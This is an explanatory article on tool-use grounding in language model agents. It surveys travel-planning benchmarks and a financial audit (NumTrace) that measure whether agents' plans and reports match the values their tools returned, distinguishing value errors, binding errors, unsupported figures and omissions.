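# Tool-use grounding in language model agents: whether plans match the values their tools returned

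## What it means for a plan to match its tool results

A language model agent is a language model connected to tools, which are other programs it can ask for data or actions while it works on a task. Travel planning is a standard demonstration. The traveller types a request, and the agent queries tools for train times, prices, opening hours and travel durations, then writes an itinerary that cites them. Tool-use grounding concerns whether the itinerary matches that data, such as whether a time of 08:14 in the plan is the one the timetable tool returned and belongs to the train the traveller means to take. Mismatches can occur even when every tool has worked, and they can't be detected from the itinerary's prose alone.

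### From request to plan

As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, a developer gives the model a list of tools and the form of input each one takes. When the model needs data, it emits a structured message with a tool's name and arguments, such as a route tool with an origin and a destination. Ordinary code outside the model, called the harness, runs the query and adds the result, called the tool return, to the conversation. The harness then sends the whole conversation back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer instead of requesting another call. The trace is the full log, from the traveller's message through the calls and returns to the finished plan.

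OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* gives a simple example. A user asks about the weather in Paris, the model calls a weather tool with Paris as the location, and the tool returns a temperature of 25 and the unit C. The model then writes, "The weather in Paris today is 25C." Only the number and unit come from the returned record. "Paris" comes from the call, and "today" comes from the fact that the tool reports current weather. So even a one-line answer takes more than copying the record, because the model has to combine the returned temperature with a place and a day from elsewhere in the trace.

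An itinerary contains many values that must match tool results. Google's *Grounding AI agents with real-world geospatial context using Maps Grounding Lite MCP* describes a sample travel planner (MCP is the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to tools). The planner's three tools search for places, look up the weather and compute routes. Its instructions require the model to verify opening hours and addresses, and to give a travel mode and an exact number of minutes between consecutive stops. For a day with six stops, the model must therefore write out six sets of opening hours and five durations.

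### Why the last step can go wrong

On a conventional booking site, a program fetches the departure time from a database and places the same characters on the page. An agent's model usually generates the plan one token at a time instead (a token is a word, a piece of a word or a few digits), and each token depends on the conversation so far. If a tool returns a departure time of 08:14, the plan isn't guaranteed to contain it, because the model must give those characters a high enough probability at that point.

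In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) show that if a model gets each token wrong with a small probability ε, its chance of getting all T tokens right falls roughly as (1 − ε)^T. They asked eleven open models to copy lists of decimals, each decimal more than twenty digits long, into a Python program. The best model copied all 100 numbers correctly in every run, but no model had a perfect run with 300 numbers. Miscopying is probably not the main danger for a trip plan, because an itinerary has only a few dozen short values and the models behind current agents are stronger than most of those tested. It can still happen, though, because a model copies correctly only with some probability, however high.

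Choosing which value to copy is a separate problem. A route tool may return durations for several legs and modes of travel, and the model has to pick the one that matches the leg and mode it is planning. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) examines how nine open models do this kind of lookup internally on toy lists, such as who loves which food. One mechanism works by position. The model locates the clause that mentions pie and retrieves the name in the same clause. In lists of twenty clauses, each linking three items, this worked well near the beginning and end but became imprecise in the middle, where it accounted for only about a fifth of a small Gemma model's behaviour. The models compensate with two other mechanisms, one that goes from a word to its partner and one that points directly at the answer. A model reading a timetable with twenty near-identical rows might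 therefore copy a value from a neighbouring row, though this is an inference from toy lists and from models of 2 to 72 billion parameters.

Sometimes the tools don't return a value that the plan needs. In Google's sample planner, the instructions require each leg to have a mode ("Walk, Transit, or Drive") and exact minutes from the route tool, but that tool covers only driving and walking. For a leg by public transport, the model can either leave out the minutes, which breaks the instruction, or write a number from somewhere else. That number might be the driving time, or it might come from parametric memory, meaning what the model retains from training. *Beyond Fluency* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar tendency for models to continue with plausible text after a failed call instead of reporting the failure. It is a position paper by Google engineers that argues from the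 literature and industrial experience and reports no measurements of its own.

Developers can pass some values between tools, or from a tool to the screen, without having the model copy them. Usually every intermediate result passes through the model, and Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* warns that copying mistakes become more likely when the data are large or complex. It describes an alternative in which the model writes a short program that calls the tools and carries values from one to the next. In the version Anthropic documents for its own platform, intermediate results never enter the model's context. In apps built for ChatGPT, OpenAI passes a tool's structured data straight to the component on the screen, while the model reads the same data to write its prose. The screen could still show a correct timetable above a paragraph with the wrong departure time, so the model's prose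 needs checking.

### Grounding, value match and binding

Checking a plan starts with its individual claims. A claim is one checkable statement, such as "the train leaves at 08:14", and it is grounded if the tool returns in the trace support it. The usual test comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). Under this test, a source P supports a statement s if an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to P, s". For an agent, P is the set of tool returns, read together with the calls that produced them. The statement must also be understandable on its own once the reader knows the time at which it applies. "It takes 22 minutes" fails this requirement because it doesn't specify what takes 22 minutes, from where to where, or by what means.

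A claim in a plan can match a tool's return in value and in binding, which a casual check tends to merge. Value match means that the number or text in the claim equals the one in the return. Binding is what the value refers to: which item, day, unit, travel mode or number of people. A claim can have the right value but the wrong binding, so *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) gives each figure in a financial report separate verdicts for value, binding and support.

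Checking whether a plan's values match its tool results requires a tolerance. Haque and colleagues counted a rounded decimal as missing, which suits cryptographic constants. But a traveller loses nothing if the plan says "about 40 minutes" where the tool returned 38, or "8.14 am" where it returned 08:14. Rounding 38 minutes to 40 would matter for a connection with a three-minute margin, so no single tolerance fits a whole itinerary.

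Some figures in a plan don't appear in any tool result because the agent computed them. A trip total is the typical example of such a derived value. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a source gives the running times of the *Lord of the Rings* films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but accepting the claim also requires knowing that those three films make up the trilogy and assuming that all three figures are for the theatrical editions. A derived value is grounded when its inputs are grounded, their bindings fit the question and the operation is the right one. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (Perez, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about a neighbourhood without having the model derive values. Code computes every density and ratio beforehand and the model puts the finished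 numbers into words, so each figure in the answer can be checked against a known value.

### Three separate questions

A plan can make a trip go wrong in three ways, each of which calls for a different repair. The agent may have called the wrong tool or used the wrong arguments, the plan may not match what the tool returned, or what the tool returned may be false.

*LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for legal agents, distinguishes calling errors from reporting errors. For example, an agent makes a calling error if it sends the wrong article number to a statute search, and a reporting error if the tool correctly returns a case dated 2018 but the agent reads the date as 2008. Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) point out in *ToolHACE* that most tool-use benchmarks score the call but not the written answer. Their dataset labels answers for contradicted, unsupported and omitted content.

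An agent can make a wrong call and also write a plan that doesn't match the result. Suppose the traveller leaves on Friday and the agent queries the timetable for Saturday, which returns 08:14. If the plan lists a Saturday train at 08:14, it matches the result, and the only error is in the call. If it lists a Friday train at 08:14, the call was wrong and the plan also presents a Saturday time as a Friday one. To tell these cases apart, an auditor needs the arguments of the call as well as the returned time.

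A plan can match its tool results and still be false. If a museum changed its hours last week and the tool still returns the old ones, a plan that uses them is grounded but wrong. A model may also ignore the returned hours, answer from its training and be right. Perez notes that evaluations of geographic answers generally score only whether the answer is correct about the world, so they cannot distinguish a model that used the map data from one that ignored the data and happened to be right. His benchmark labels each claim twice, once for where it came from and once for whether it is correct. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar division, with one test for answers that must rest on a supplied document and others for knowledge of the world.

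In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) separate the question of whether a source supports a claim, contradicts it, or does neither from the question of whether the claim is true. They study general-knowledge questions with short reference answers, and they consider it a mistake to mark down an answer for adding something true that the reference doesn't support. They exempt tasks in which the answer is supposed to rest on supplied evidence, and a trip plan is mostly that kind of task. The traveller assumes that somebody looked up the prices in the plan, and if a remembered price happens to be current, that is no reason to trust the next one.

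Anyone with the trace can determine whether a plan matches its tool results, even months later, without checking those results against an outside source.

### An invented itinerary

In a made-up example, two people ask an agent to plan a two-night city break, Sunday to Tuesday. The agent calls suitable tools with correct arguments, and the tools return only correct values, so every error in the plan comes from how the agent wrote it.

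| Item | What the tools returned | What the plan contains | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound train | departs 08:14, €64 per person | train at 08:40 | contradicted value |
| Museum | Tuesday to Sunday 10:00–18:00, closed Monday | Monday visit, "open 10:00–18:00" | right hours, wrong day |
| Museum to restaurant | 38 minutes by metro, 22 by car | metro ride, 22 minutes | right number, wrong travel mode |
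| Dinner | no price | €30 each | unsupported value |
| Train and hotel | €64 per person; double room at €110 a night, two nights | €284 in total | correct sum, wrong input |

The train time is the clearest case. No tool returned 08:40, and the timetable lists a different time for the same train. Searching the trace for "08:40" would reveal the mismatch. Travellers who trust the plan reach the platform up to 26 minutes after their train has left, and if their tickets are valid only for that departure, they may have to pay another €128.

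The plan, by contrast, copies the museum's hours exactly, but it applies them to Monday, the one day the museum is closed. The couple waste part of Monday going there, although they could have moved the visit to Tuesday without any drawback. The metro ride contains the same kind of error. The plan allows 22 minutes for it, which is the time between the same two places by car, so the couple arrive 16 minutes late for dinner and may lose their table. Both are binding errors, and a check that only tests whether each number appears somewhere in the tool returns would miss them.

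In Valjakka and colleagues' terms, the tool results contradict the museum and metro claims, as they do the train time, because the museum is closed on Monday and the metro takes 38 minutes. Binding errors deserve a separate class because simple checks miss them and because they come from mixing up values rather than garbling or inventing one. A binding error also doesn't have to contradict the results. If the route tool had returned only the driving time, as Google's sample tool would, "22 minutes by metro" would be unsupported but wouldn't conflict with anything in the trace.

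The dinner price in the actual example is unsupported, because no tool returned a price. No tool result contradicts €30 either, and the figure might be right. It may have come from parametric memory or from a general sense of what dinner costs, but we can't tell which from the trace. If the restaurant charges €55 a head, the couple will spend €50 more than they planned. A plan that read "no price found, perhaps €30 each" would give the same number without misleading anyone about its source.

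The total is the hardest of the five to spot because the arithmetic is correct. Two nights at €110 make €220, and 64 + 220 = 284. But €64 is the fare for one person and two are travelling, so the total should be 128 + 220 = 348. Repeating the addition won't reveal the error; a reader has to compare "per person" in the tool's return with "two people" in the request. The plan's total leaves the couple €64 short. If they add the invented dinner price to it, they will budget €344, which is less than the train and hotel alone cost.

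Omission is a sixth kind of error, and a grader who checks only the claims in the plan will miss it. Suppose the museum tool had also returned a last-entry time of 17:00, and a corrected plan sends the couple there on Tuesday at 17:15 with the note "open until 18:00". The day and opening hours are right, but the couple cannot get in. Cheng and colleagues address the same problem in their test on questions about images by judging each answer separately for contradictions and for whether it covers the essential facts. An answer counts as accurate only if it passes both checks. Deciding which facts are essential is difficult. A tool may return a museum's phone number, its café's menu and forty reviews, and a good plan leaves out nearly all of that. The last-entry time matters to a couple who arrive at 17:15 but hardly at all to one that arrives at 10:30, so a grader has to compare the tool results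 with the traveller's schedule.

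## Benchmarks that compare finished travel plans with stored data

Since 2024, researchers have built travel benchmarks in which a program compares an agent's finished plan with a store of travel data. Most use a sandbox, a fixed copy of tool data, so every agent gets the same answer to the same query. The grading program can access the whole store, so it can look up a hotel or train from the plan without reading the agent's trace. This makes it easy to score thousands of plans. The benchmarks differ greatly in how well their scores measure grounding.

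### TravelPlanner and the sandbox rule

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the earliest of these benchmarks, contains 1,225 requests for trips in the United States. The requests fall into nine groups by trip length and number of requirements, such as a budget. The agent collects information with tools and writes a day-by-day plan. A program then checks the plan against the traveller's requirements and unstated common-sense rules, such as not eating at the same restaurant twice.

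One of TravelPlanner's common-sense rules is that everything in the plan must be in the sandbox, and anything that isn't counts as a hallucination. *TripTailor* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) kept this rule for a much larger sandbox with real data from 40 Chinese cities, whereas TravelPlanner's data were mostly simulated.

Scores on TravelPlanner rose quickly. Shen and colleagues recount that GPT-4 satisfied every constraint in 0.6% of cases in the original test. A later system that passed each draft through outside checkers and back to the model reached 20.6%. Another, which combined a language model with an algorithmic solver, reached 97%. Neither the 0.6% nor the 97% measures how often plans misreport their data.

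### Why a pass rate doesn't measure grounding

A plan passes only if it meets every constraint, so a model can have a low pass rate even if it invents very few details. In TripTailor, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, produced plans for 703 test requests. Of these plans, 96.6% stayed within the sandbox of stored data, but only 21.5% passed all the checks. Most of the failures had causes other than invented details. Only 44.0% of the plans kept meals within the requested price range, 64.2% gave the attractions a suitable amount of time, and 76.8% stayed within the budget.

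A high pass rate can also hide wrong values. Suppose a tool returns a dinner price of €55 a head and the plan gives €30. If the plan for two travellers is €100 under budget, it passes the budget rule with either price. A checker that adds up the stored prices instead of the plan's prices doesn't check the figure the travellers will read. The sandbox rule doesn't catch this kind of error, because it tests whether something exists in the store. The museum in the invented itinerary above and its opening hours both exist, but the plan applies the hours to the wrong day.

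A plan can match the stored data even if the agent never looked anything up, a problem Perez noted in evaluations of geographic answers. A mismatch is usually more informative. In a simple sandbox, the tools can return only what the store holds, so a train in the plan that isn't in the store can't have come from a tool.

Harder benchmarks have brought pass rates back down, but mostly by making the planning more difficult. *WorldTravel* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 150 requests for trips in five European cities. Each schedule must accommodate timed museum entries, restaurant closures, minimum visit lengths and travel times. The best model, GPT-5.2, produced a workable schedule for 32.7% of the requests when the tools returned text and 19.3% when they returned screenshots of web pages.

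To test whether the models were failing because they lacked the right values, Wang and colleagues took 30 of the hardest requests and put all the correct time slots, opening periods and travel times into the model's instructions. GPT-5.2 solved 11 of the 30 with or without this help. GPT-5.1 went from four to five, and ByteDance's Doubao-1.8-Pro fell from four to one. So finding the values was not the main obstacle. A model could still have misused a value it was given or scheduled badly, and the pass rate doesn't show which happened. One failed plan from the benchmark includes a morning visit to an exhibition whose tours start at 14:00, 16:00 and 17:00. The model may have misread the times or ignored them.

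Misread values probably explain some of the drop from text to screenshots, since the models had to see which slots had sold out. Wang and colleagues also check some derived values. A workable schedule earns credit for a price only if it picks the right tickets, such as a family pass instead of three single tickets, and gets the exact total. GPT-5.2 met 85.3% of these softer requirements with text and 76.8% with screenshots, but those figures also cover the choice of hotel, so they don't give an error rate for prices alone.

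*GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does include consistency with tool returns among its pass conditions. The agent plans a trip for two to six simulated travellers, who reveal their wishes in a group chat, and a program runs nine checks on the final plan. Seven concern the plan's structure, such as whether there is a hotel for every night and whether anyone has to be in two places at once. The other two compare the plan with travel data, requiring each visit to fall within opening hours and each item to have a cost consistent with the tool return.

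No model got more than 12% of its plans through all nine checks. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus reached 12%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 8% and GPT-5.1 1%. These low scores don't necessarily mean poor grounding, because the most common error by far was leaving out local transport between two stops. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did this about 42,000 times in 1,950 runs, an average of more than 21 times per run. The next most common error was starting a journey from the wrong place.

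Cheng and colleagues place conflicts with opening hours in a group of errors they describe as 5 to 50 times less frequent, but that doesn't make them rare. An error 50 times less frequent than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's missing transport would still occur about 840 times in those 1,950 runs. Their written analysis doesn't include the most useful number for judging grounding, a count of costs that differ from the tool return.

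### Checking a plan cell by cell

*VeriTrip* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring grounding because it scores individual values. The researchers saved fixed copies of 8,210 web documents and 4,146 images covering 15 cities in China and the United States. The documents include booking pages, official notices and travellers' own posts. An agent can search this collection and open its documents, but it never sees the fact base used for grading. The researchers built most of that fact base from the same documents, using a language model to extract the facts and people to check every entry. It contains about 74,000 entries, mostly for trains and flights.

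The benchmark has 228 requests, each with a photo of a place that the agent has to identify. The agent must return its plan as a set of tables. For every train or flight, it fills in the number, date, stations, departure and arrival times, and price. A program then compares the cells with the fact base. Times and numbers have to match exactly, while names only have to be close in meaning. The agent has to write times in the form 08:14 and prices as whole numbers, so differences in notation shouldn't lower its score. The plan's factual reliability is the percentage of correct cells.

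| Model | Correct cells, simple tasks | Tool calls, simple tasks | Correct cells, complex tasks | Tool calls, complex tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.8% | 32 | 68.6% | 37 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.8% | 6 | 65.9% | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 48.2% | 8 | 51.4% | 11 |
| o3 | 46.8% | 25 | 53.4% | 31 |
| GPT-5-mini | 42.0% | 8 | 49.1% | 12 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 41.3% | 19 | 45.6% | 29 |

Even the best models got about a third of the cells wrong, and most of the eleven models tested got about half wrong. The scores leave out runs that didn't produce a readable plan. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced readable plans for 69% of the simple tasks and 77% of the complex ones. The factual reliability score also leaves out restaurants, which Xu and colleagues use only to check the traveller's preferences.

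The errors were concentrated in two areas, though Xu and colleagues give no percentages in their discussion. The first was the length of visits, which often differed from the official recommendation. I hesitate to call this misreporting, since an agent that allows one hour for a museum is choosing how to spend the day and isn't necessarily claiming anything about the museum. The second was train and flight numbers and exact departure and arrival times. Errors here matter much more for grounding because these details are not the traveller's to choose.

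Xu and colleagues trace many of the errors to what agents do after a failed search. Agents often filled the gap from parametric memory instead of searching again, although they were instructed not to answer from existing knowledge and to call the tools again if the information was incomplete.

An agent can also retrieve a real value and attach it to the wrong item. In one case, Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max searched for a high-speed train, got a result for a different date, and put the train number into the plan anyway. The program marked every cell for that train as wrong. Because each train has seven cells, a single binding error like this can lower the score several times. In another case, the search tool returned document identifiers for GPT-4o-mini to cite as evidence, but the model cited documents "1", "2" and "3", which match nothing the tool returned.

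### What a wrong cell can mean

A cell in VeriTrip can be wrong because the agent never retrieved the fact, copied it incorrectly, or used a fact about another day or another train. The score doesn't distinguish between these causes. The researchers suggest that Qwen3-VL-235B, which searched a lot and scored poorly, finds the right documents but has trouble transcribing their contents. They may be right, but to confirm it, someone would have to search the trace for the correct value of each wrong cell.

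Some wrong cells may be grounded. The researchers kept outdated opinions, conflicting reviews and factual errors in the document collection to make it resemble the real web. If an agent accurately copied an outdated opening time from an old post, the cell would be grounded but still count as wrong.

Misleading documents about attractions probably explain only a small part of the errors. When Xu and colleagues replaced them with neutral ones, GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 47.3% to 48.9%, and GPT-4o's rose by about 3.5 points. Qwen-VL-Max did slightly worse with the neutral documents.

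A cell can also be correct when the agent didn't use its search results. A model can name Boston's Museum of Fine Arts without searching, for example. Departure times are much harder to guess, so a match there is better evidence that the agent used what it found. A separate score for each field would therefore be more useful than the overall percentage.

### Does more searching make plans more accurate?

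Xu and colleagues conclude that pushing agents to search keeps them from relying on memory. All eleven models made more tool calls and had a higher share of correct cells on complex tasks than on simple ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which searched the most, had the highest score on complex tasks.

The comparison between models gives this reading little support. On simple tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 6 calls and scored 63.8%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 32 and scored 62.8%. OpenAI's o3 made about three times as many calls as GPT-4o and scored slightly lower. Across all eleven models, the correlation between the number of calls and the score is about 0.26 on simple tasks and 0.18 on complex ones, and there are too few models to distinguish either figure from zero. The researchers acknowledge that Qwen3-VL-235B gained little from its many searches.

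The rise from simple to complex tasks is more consistent, but the tasks differ in trip length as well as in how much searching they require. Complex trips last three to seven days and simple ones two to five. A longer trip has more attractions but usually still has one journey out and one back, so the cells that agents find hardest make up a smaller share of the total.

To see how large this effect could be, suppose an agent always gets 30% of transport cells right and 70% of the others. The two journeys take up 14 cells. The agent scores 50% if the plan has 14 other cells and 57% if it has 28, even though its accuracy on each kind of cell is the same. Most of the models gained between three and nine points, so a shift in the mix of cells could account for much of the improvement. I can't tell whether it does without scores for each field.

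In the closest thing to an experiment on this question, the agent either had to identify the place in a photo with an image search or was given its name. GPT-4o scored 56.1% when it had to search and 52.6% when it was given the name. The researchers think that uncertainty about the place led the model to look things up, while a familiar name led it to rely on memory. Qwen-VL-Max showed a similar difference, but GPT-4o-mini did not. Another table in the same paper lists GPT-4o's score in what appears to be the image-search condition as 52.7%, which would leave almost no difference.

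The VeriTrip results don't show that an agent making 30 calls will generally be more accurate than one making 8. A better test would give the same agent the same requests and change only the number of searches it may make. Searching may still help up to a point, since an agent that never looks up a train is unlikely to report its departure time correctly.

### Plans written from supplied data

In TripTailor's main tests, the models did almost no searching. Shen and colleagues gave them the relevant travel information in advance, to measure planning rather than information-gathering. If a plan included something that wasn't in the sandbox, a failed search couldn't be the reason.

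Under these conditions, 96.6% of GPT-4o's plans and 93.3% of DeepSeek-V3's stayed within the sandbox. Only 78.0% of the plans from o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, did so, even though o1-mini did better than DeepSeek-V3 on the combined checks. So more than a fifth of o1-mini's plans contained at least one item that the graders couldn't find in data of the kind it had been given.

GPT-4o's results differ sharply between TripTailor and VeriTrip. In TripTailor, 3.4% of its plans contained something from outside the sandbox, while in VeriTrip about half of its individual cells were wrong. If a plan contains 40 checkable items and the errors are independent, the TripTailor rate means that fewer than one item in a thousand is wrong.

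Part of this large gap must come from how the benchmarks count. TripTailor uses a language model to extract the places and activities in a plan and then looks for them in the sandbox, which is a much looser test than an exact match on a departure time. Having the data in advance probably also helps a lot. If so, many of the wrong cells in VeriTrip come from facts the agent never found, and fewer from facts it found but reported incorrectly.

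Supplying the data doesn't prevent binding errors. Shen and colleagues found that o1-mini sometimes invented travel details but more often confused real ones. It mixed up transport arrangements and listed a restaurant as an attraction. They don't report how often it made either kind of error. A restaurant listed as an attraction does exist in the sandbox, so it would pass a check for existence alone, and there could be many more binding errors than the 78.0% suggests.

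### Model judges' scores for invented details

Some benchmarks also use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output, to look for invented details. In GroupTravelBench, the judge rates each run from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including hallucination, for which it must consider whether every price, place name and time can be traced to a tool return. This test is very close to the definition of grounding and, unlike a comparison with a database, takes into account what the agent received.

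On a scale from 0 to 100, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 86.8 for hallucination and GPT-5.1 scored 77.3. Scores across the tested models ranged from 16 to 87, a wider spread than for any other quality the judge rated. The scores are average ratings, so 77.3 doesn't mean that 22.7% of the details were false.

Exact numbers may also be checked less closely than the wording suggests. The judge is told not to score exact numerical matching because the nine automatic checks are supposed to cover it. But those checks, as Cheng and colleagues list them, require a train with a feasible schedule and don't mention comparing its departure time with the one the tool returned. Both the judge and the checks could therefore miss a plan that lists a train at 08:40 when the tool returned 08:14.

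Cheng and colleagues link DeepSeek-V4-Pro's better hallucination score to its 34 tool calls per task, compared with 12 for GPT-5.1. As in VeriTrip, other models fit this pattern less well. Qwen3.5-Flash made about 20 calls per task, but its most common hallucination rating was 2 out of 5.

Many of the tool returns in GroupTravelBench are artificial. The sandbox holds more than 250,000 stored returns from real services, but agents phrase their queries so variously that often no stored return fits exactly. Another language model then writes a plausible return, using eight similar stored ones as examples. For the four models for which the paper gives figures, only 38% to 67% of calls found a stored return. Overall scores hardly changed when agents used the live services instead, so this may not matter much for comparing models. But a plan can correctly use a train time that the tool returned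 even though that train doesn't exist in any real timetable, and checking the plan against real timetables would then wrongly count it as ungrounded.

The same group's earlier benchmark, TravelBench, uses similar tools and is built from requests that people typed into a Chinese map service. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) scores whether the agent extracts information accurately from the tool returns and avoids fabricated numbers. A single rating covers both of these and the agent's use of the conversation, so there is no separate rate for wrong prices, opening hours or durations.

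A second judge reviewed the first judge's verdicts on 1,500 runs by GPT-5.1 and lowered the scores of about 3% of the runs. The researchers inspected these cases and found that most involved hallucinations the first judge had missed. The 3% leaves out the errors that the first judge caught and any that both judges missed, so it is not GPT-5.1's hallucination rate.

### How current the results are

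TripTailor tested models from 2024. The newest model in VeriTrip is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The newest in WorldTravel is GPT-5.2, and the newest in GroupTravelBench is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the first half of 2026. None of these benchmarks includes a model from the second half of 2026, so the best current agents probably make errors less often than the published rates suggest.

The size of the overestimate is hard to guess, because newer models didn't always do better on the same benchmark. In VeriTrip, GPT-5-mini had fewer correct cells than GPT-4o, which was a year older, though GPT-5-mini is a smaller and cheaper kind of model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was no better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on simple tasks and less than three points better on complex ones.

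Many newer benchmarks concentrate on other weaknesses. *Trip+* (2026), for example, covers 153 conversations in which travellers change their minds or conditions change. The agent works from a sandbox of evidence about 40 cities, and a simulator replays the finished trip minute by minute to estimate how tiring or stressful it would be. *Trip+* mainly finds that agents often lose track of what the traveller wanted and produce workable but unpleasant plans. Fixing this problem would not necessarily stop an agent from copying the wrong departure time.

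## Audits that trace each number to its source

The travel benchmarks rarely show why a value in a plan is wrong. Researchers who study financial agents have come closer by tracing each number in an agent's report to the passage it came from and checking whether it refers to the same thing in both places. Their audits also cover newer models than the travel benchmarks do. In NumTrace, Zhu and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in October 2026.

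### How NumTrace works

NumTrace contains 540 questions about 2,163 documents, nearly all of them filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The document collection is frozen, like the sandboxes in the travel benchmarks. Of the questions, 120 are about ordinary financial statements, 200 are about deferred pay that companies owe their executives, and 220 are about Form 13F, a quarterly report in which large investment managers list the shares they hold.

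Each agent answers in four stages. The model first writes up to six search queries, and the harness returns the five best-matching passages for each. Next, the model quotes the lines it will use. It then picks a scale for each number, such as thousands of dollars, and writes formulas for any calculations, which the harness evaluates. Finally, it writes a short report that cites a source for every number.

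A scoring program judges each number separately on value, binding, and support. A number passes on value if its digits match those at the cited place, allowing for rounding. If the agent computed the number, the inputs must match their sources and the arithmetic must be right. A number passes on binding if five attributes are the same in the source and the report: entity (whose number it is), concept (what it measures), period, unit, and scope (for example, one firm or a whole group). A number passes on support if the cited document is authoritative, has not been replaced by a later version, and backs both the number and these attributes.

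One question was how many shares of Take-Two Interactive the Point72 group held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which appears in a filing as the holding of one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645. The answer therefore passes the check on value but fails those on binding and support. Comparing the answer with the correct total would show that it is wrong but not why.

Zhu and colleagues call this kind of error "right number, wrong account". To measure how common it is, let V = 1 if a number passes on value and 0 if it fails, and let B be the same for binding. For N scored numbers, the error rate is

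r = (1/N) · Σ Vᵢ(1 − Bᵢ)

Each term in the sum is 1 only if the value is right and the binding is wrong. Computing r requires both verdicts for each number, because the two overall pass rates don't determine r. Suppose 90 of 100 numbers pass on value and 90 pass on binding. If the same ten numbers fail both checks, r is 0%. If ten fail on value and a different ten fail on binding, r is 10%.

### Right digits with the wrong meaning

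| Agent | Numbers scored | Pass on value | Pass on binding | Pass on support | Right value, wrong binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,454 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 92.4% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,347 | 98.8% | 94.7% | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1,568 | 95.2% | 84.6% | 78.1% | 14.9% |

The agents almost never miscopied a number, and the true value pass rates are probably even higher than those in the table. A financial analyst checked 360 of the numbers against the filings and judged that 26 of the 31 that the scoring program had failed on value were correct. After weighting the analyst's verdicts to represent all the scored numbers, the value pass rate was 99.7% overall and 99.6% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

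Binding errors were much more common, and many came from questions about group totals, such as the one about Point72. Binding pass rates on these questions were 48.5% for Claude Opus 5.5, 41.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 43.0% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. For questions about a single manager's position on the same form, the rates were 100%, 100% and 87.8%.

In half of the group errors, the agent gave one firm's holding as the group's total. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the whole Prudential group held 23,240,649 shares of the chipmaker Broadcom. That was the holding of one firm in the group, Jennison Associates, and the group's total was 28,526,203. The error is hard to spot because 23 million shares looks plausible for a large investment group, whereas a reader might notice that 256 shares is odd.

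Group totals made up 11% of the questions but 44% of the errors in which the value was right and the binding was wrong. On the other questions, the rate of these errors was 2.7% for Claude Opus 5.5, 1.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 11.3% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The group results are imprecise because they come from only nine groups. For Claude Opus 5.5, the 95% interval for the binding pass rate runs from about 29% to 68%. The analyst's review suggests that the program was too lenient on these questions. Of 14 group numbers the program passed on binding, the analyst judged 11 to be wrong, and of 59 it failed, the analyst judged only one to be right.

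Some of the other errors were much subtler. When asked how much ExxonMobil debt was due within one year, both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra gave the figure for *long-term* debt due within one year, $4.89 billion. The correct total, $4.96 billion, also includes some bank loans and is on the next line of the same table. The experiments on toy lists gave reason to expect this kind of neighbouring-row error.

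The error rates also include numbers that an agent computed correctly from the wrong inputs. One question asked for the three largest positions of Jefferies Financial Group and how the value of each had changed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash left out the largest, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, and gave the change for Alphabet shares instead. It copied both Alphabet values exactly and subtracted them correctly, so the figure is accurate for Alphabet even though it doesn't answer the question.

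If we leave out every case in which a correct calculation gave a different result from the expected one, the rates fall to 3.5% for Claude Opus 5.5, 2.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 8.3% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. That probably leaves out too much, because a correct sum of the wrong inputs can be a grounding error, as it was in the invented itinerary, where the total counted one fare for two travellers. The rate of grounding errors probably lies between these figures and those in the table.

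### How reliable the scores are

An early version of the scoring program gave Claude Opus 5.5 a binding pass rate of only 70.8%. Zhu and colleagues examined a sample of 224 failures and found that 172 were the program's fault. They identified 18 kinds of fault, such as misreading periods written in free text. Fixing these raised the pass rate to 93.8% with no change in the model's output. In a new sample of 78 failures, only two were the program's fault. Without this check, the audit would have overstated the model's binding failures nearly fivefold.

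Because the repair used only Claude Opus 5.5's reports, the program may fit that model's writing better than the others'. The analyst's review gives some reason to suspect this. By the analyst's verdicts, the binding pass rate was 94.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, 89.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 80.7% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so GPT-6 Astra loses its small lead. However, the top two models' margins of error overlap widely. Across all three agents, the analyst's rate was 88.0% and the program's was 90.6% on the same sample. The analyst could see labels from two language models while judging, which may have influenced some verdicts.

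The program left 36.8% of Claude Opus 5.5's numbers unscored but only 4.3% of GPT-6 Astra's, mostly because it couldn't match the cited source to a known fact. Each of these two models declined to give about 17% of the requested values, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash declined 3.3%. Zhu and colleagues don't rank the three agents, because an agent that declines the hard questions will have a lower error rate on the rest.

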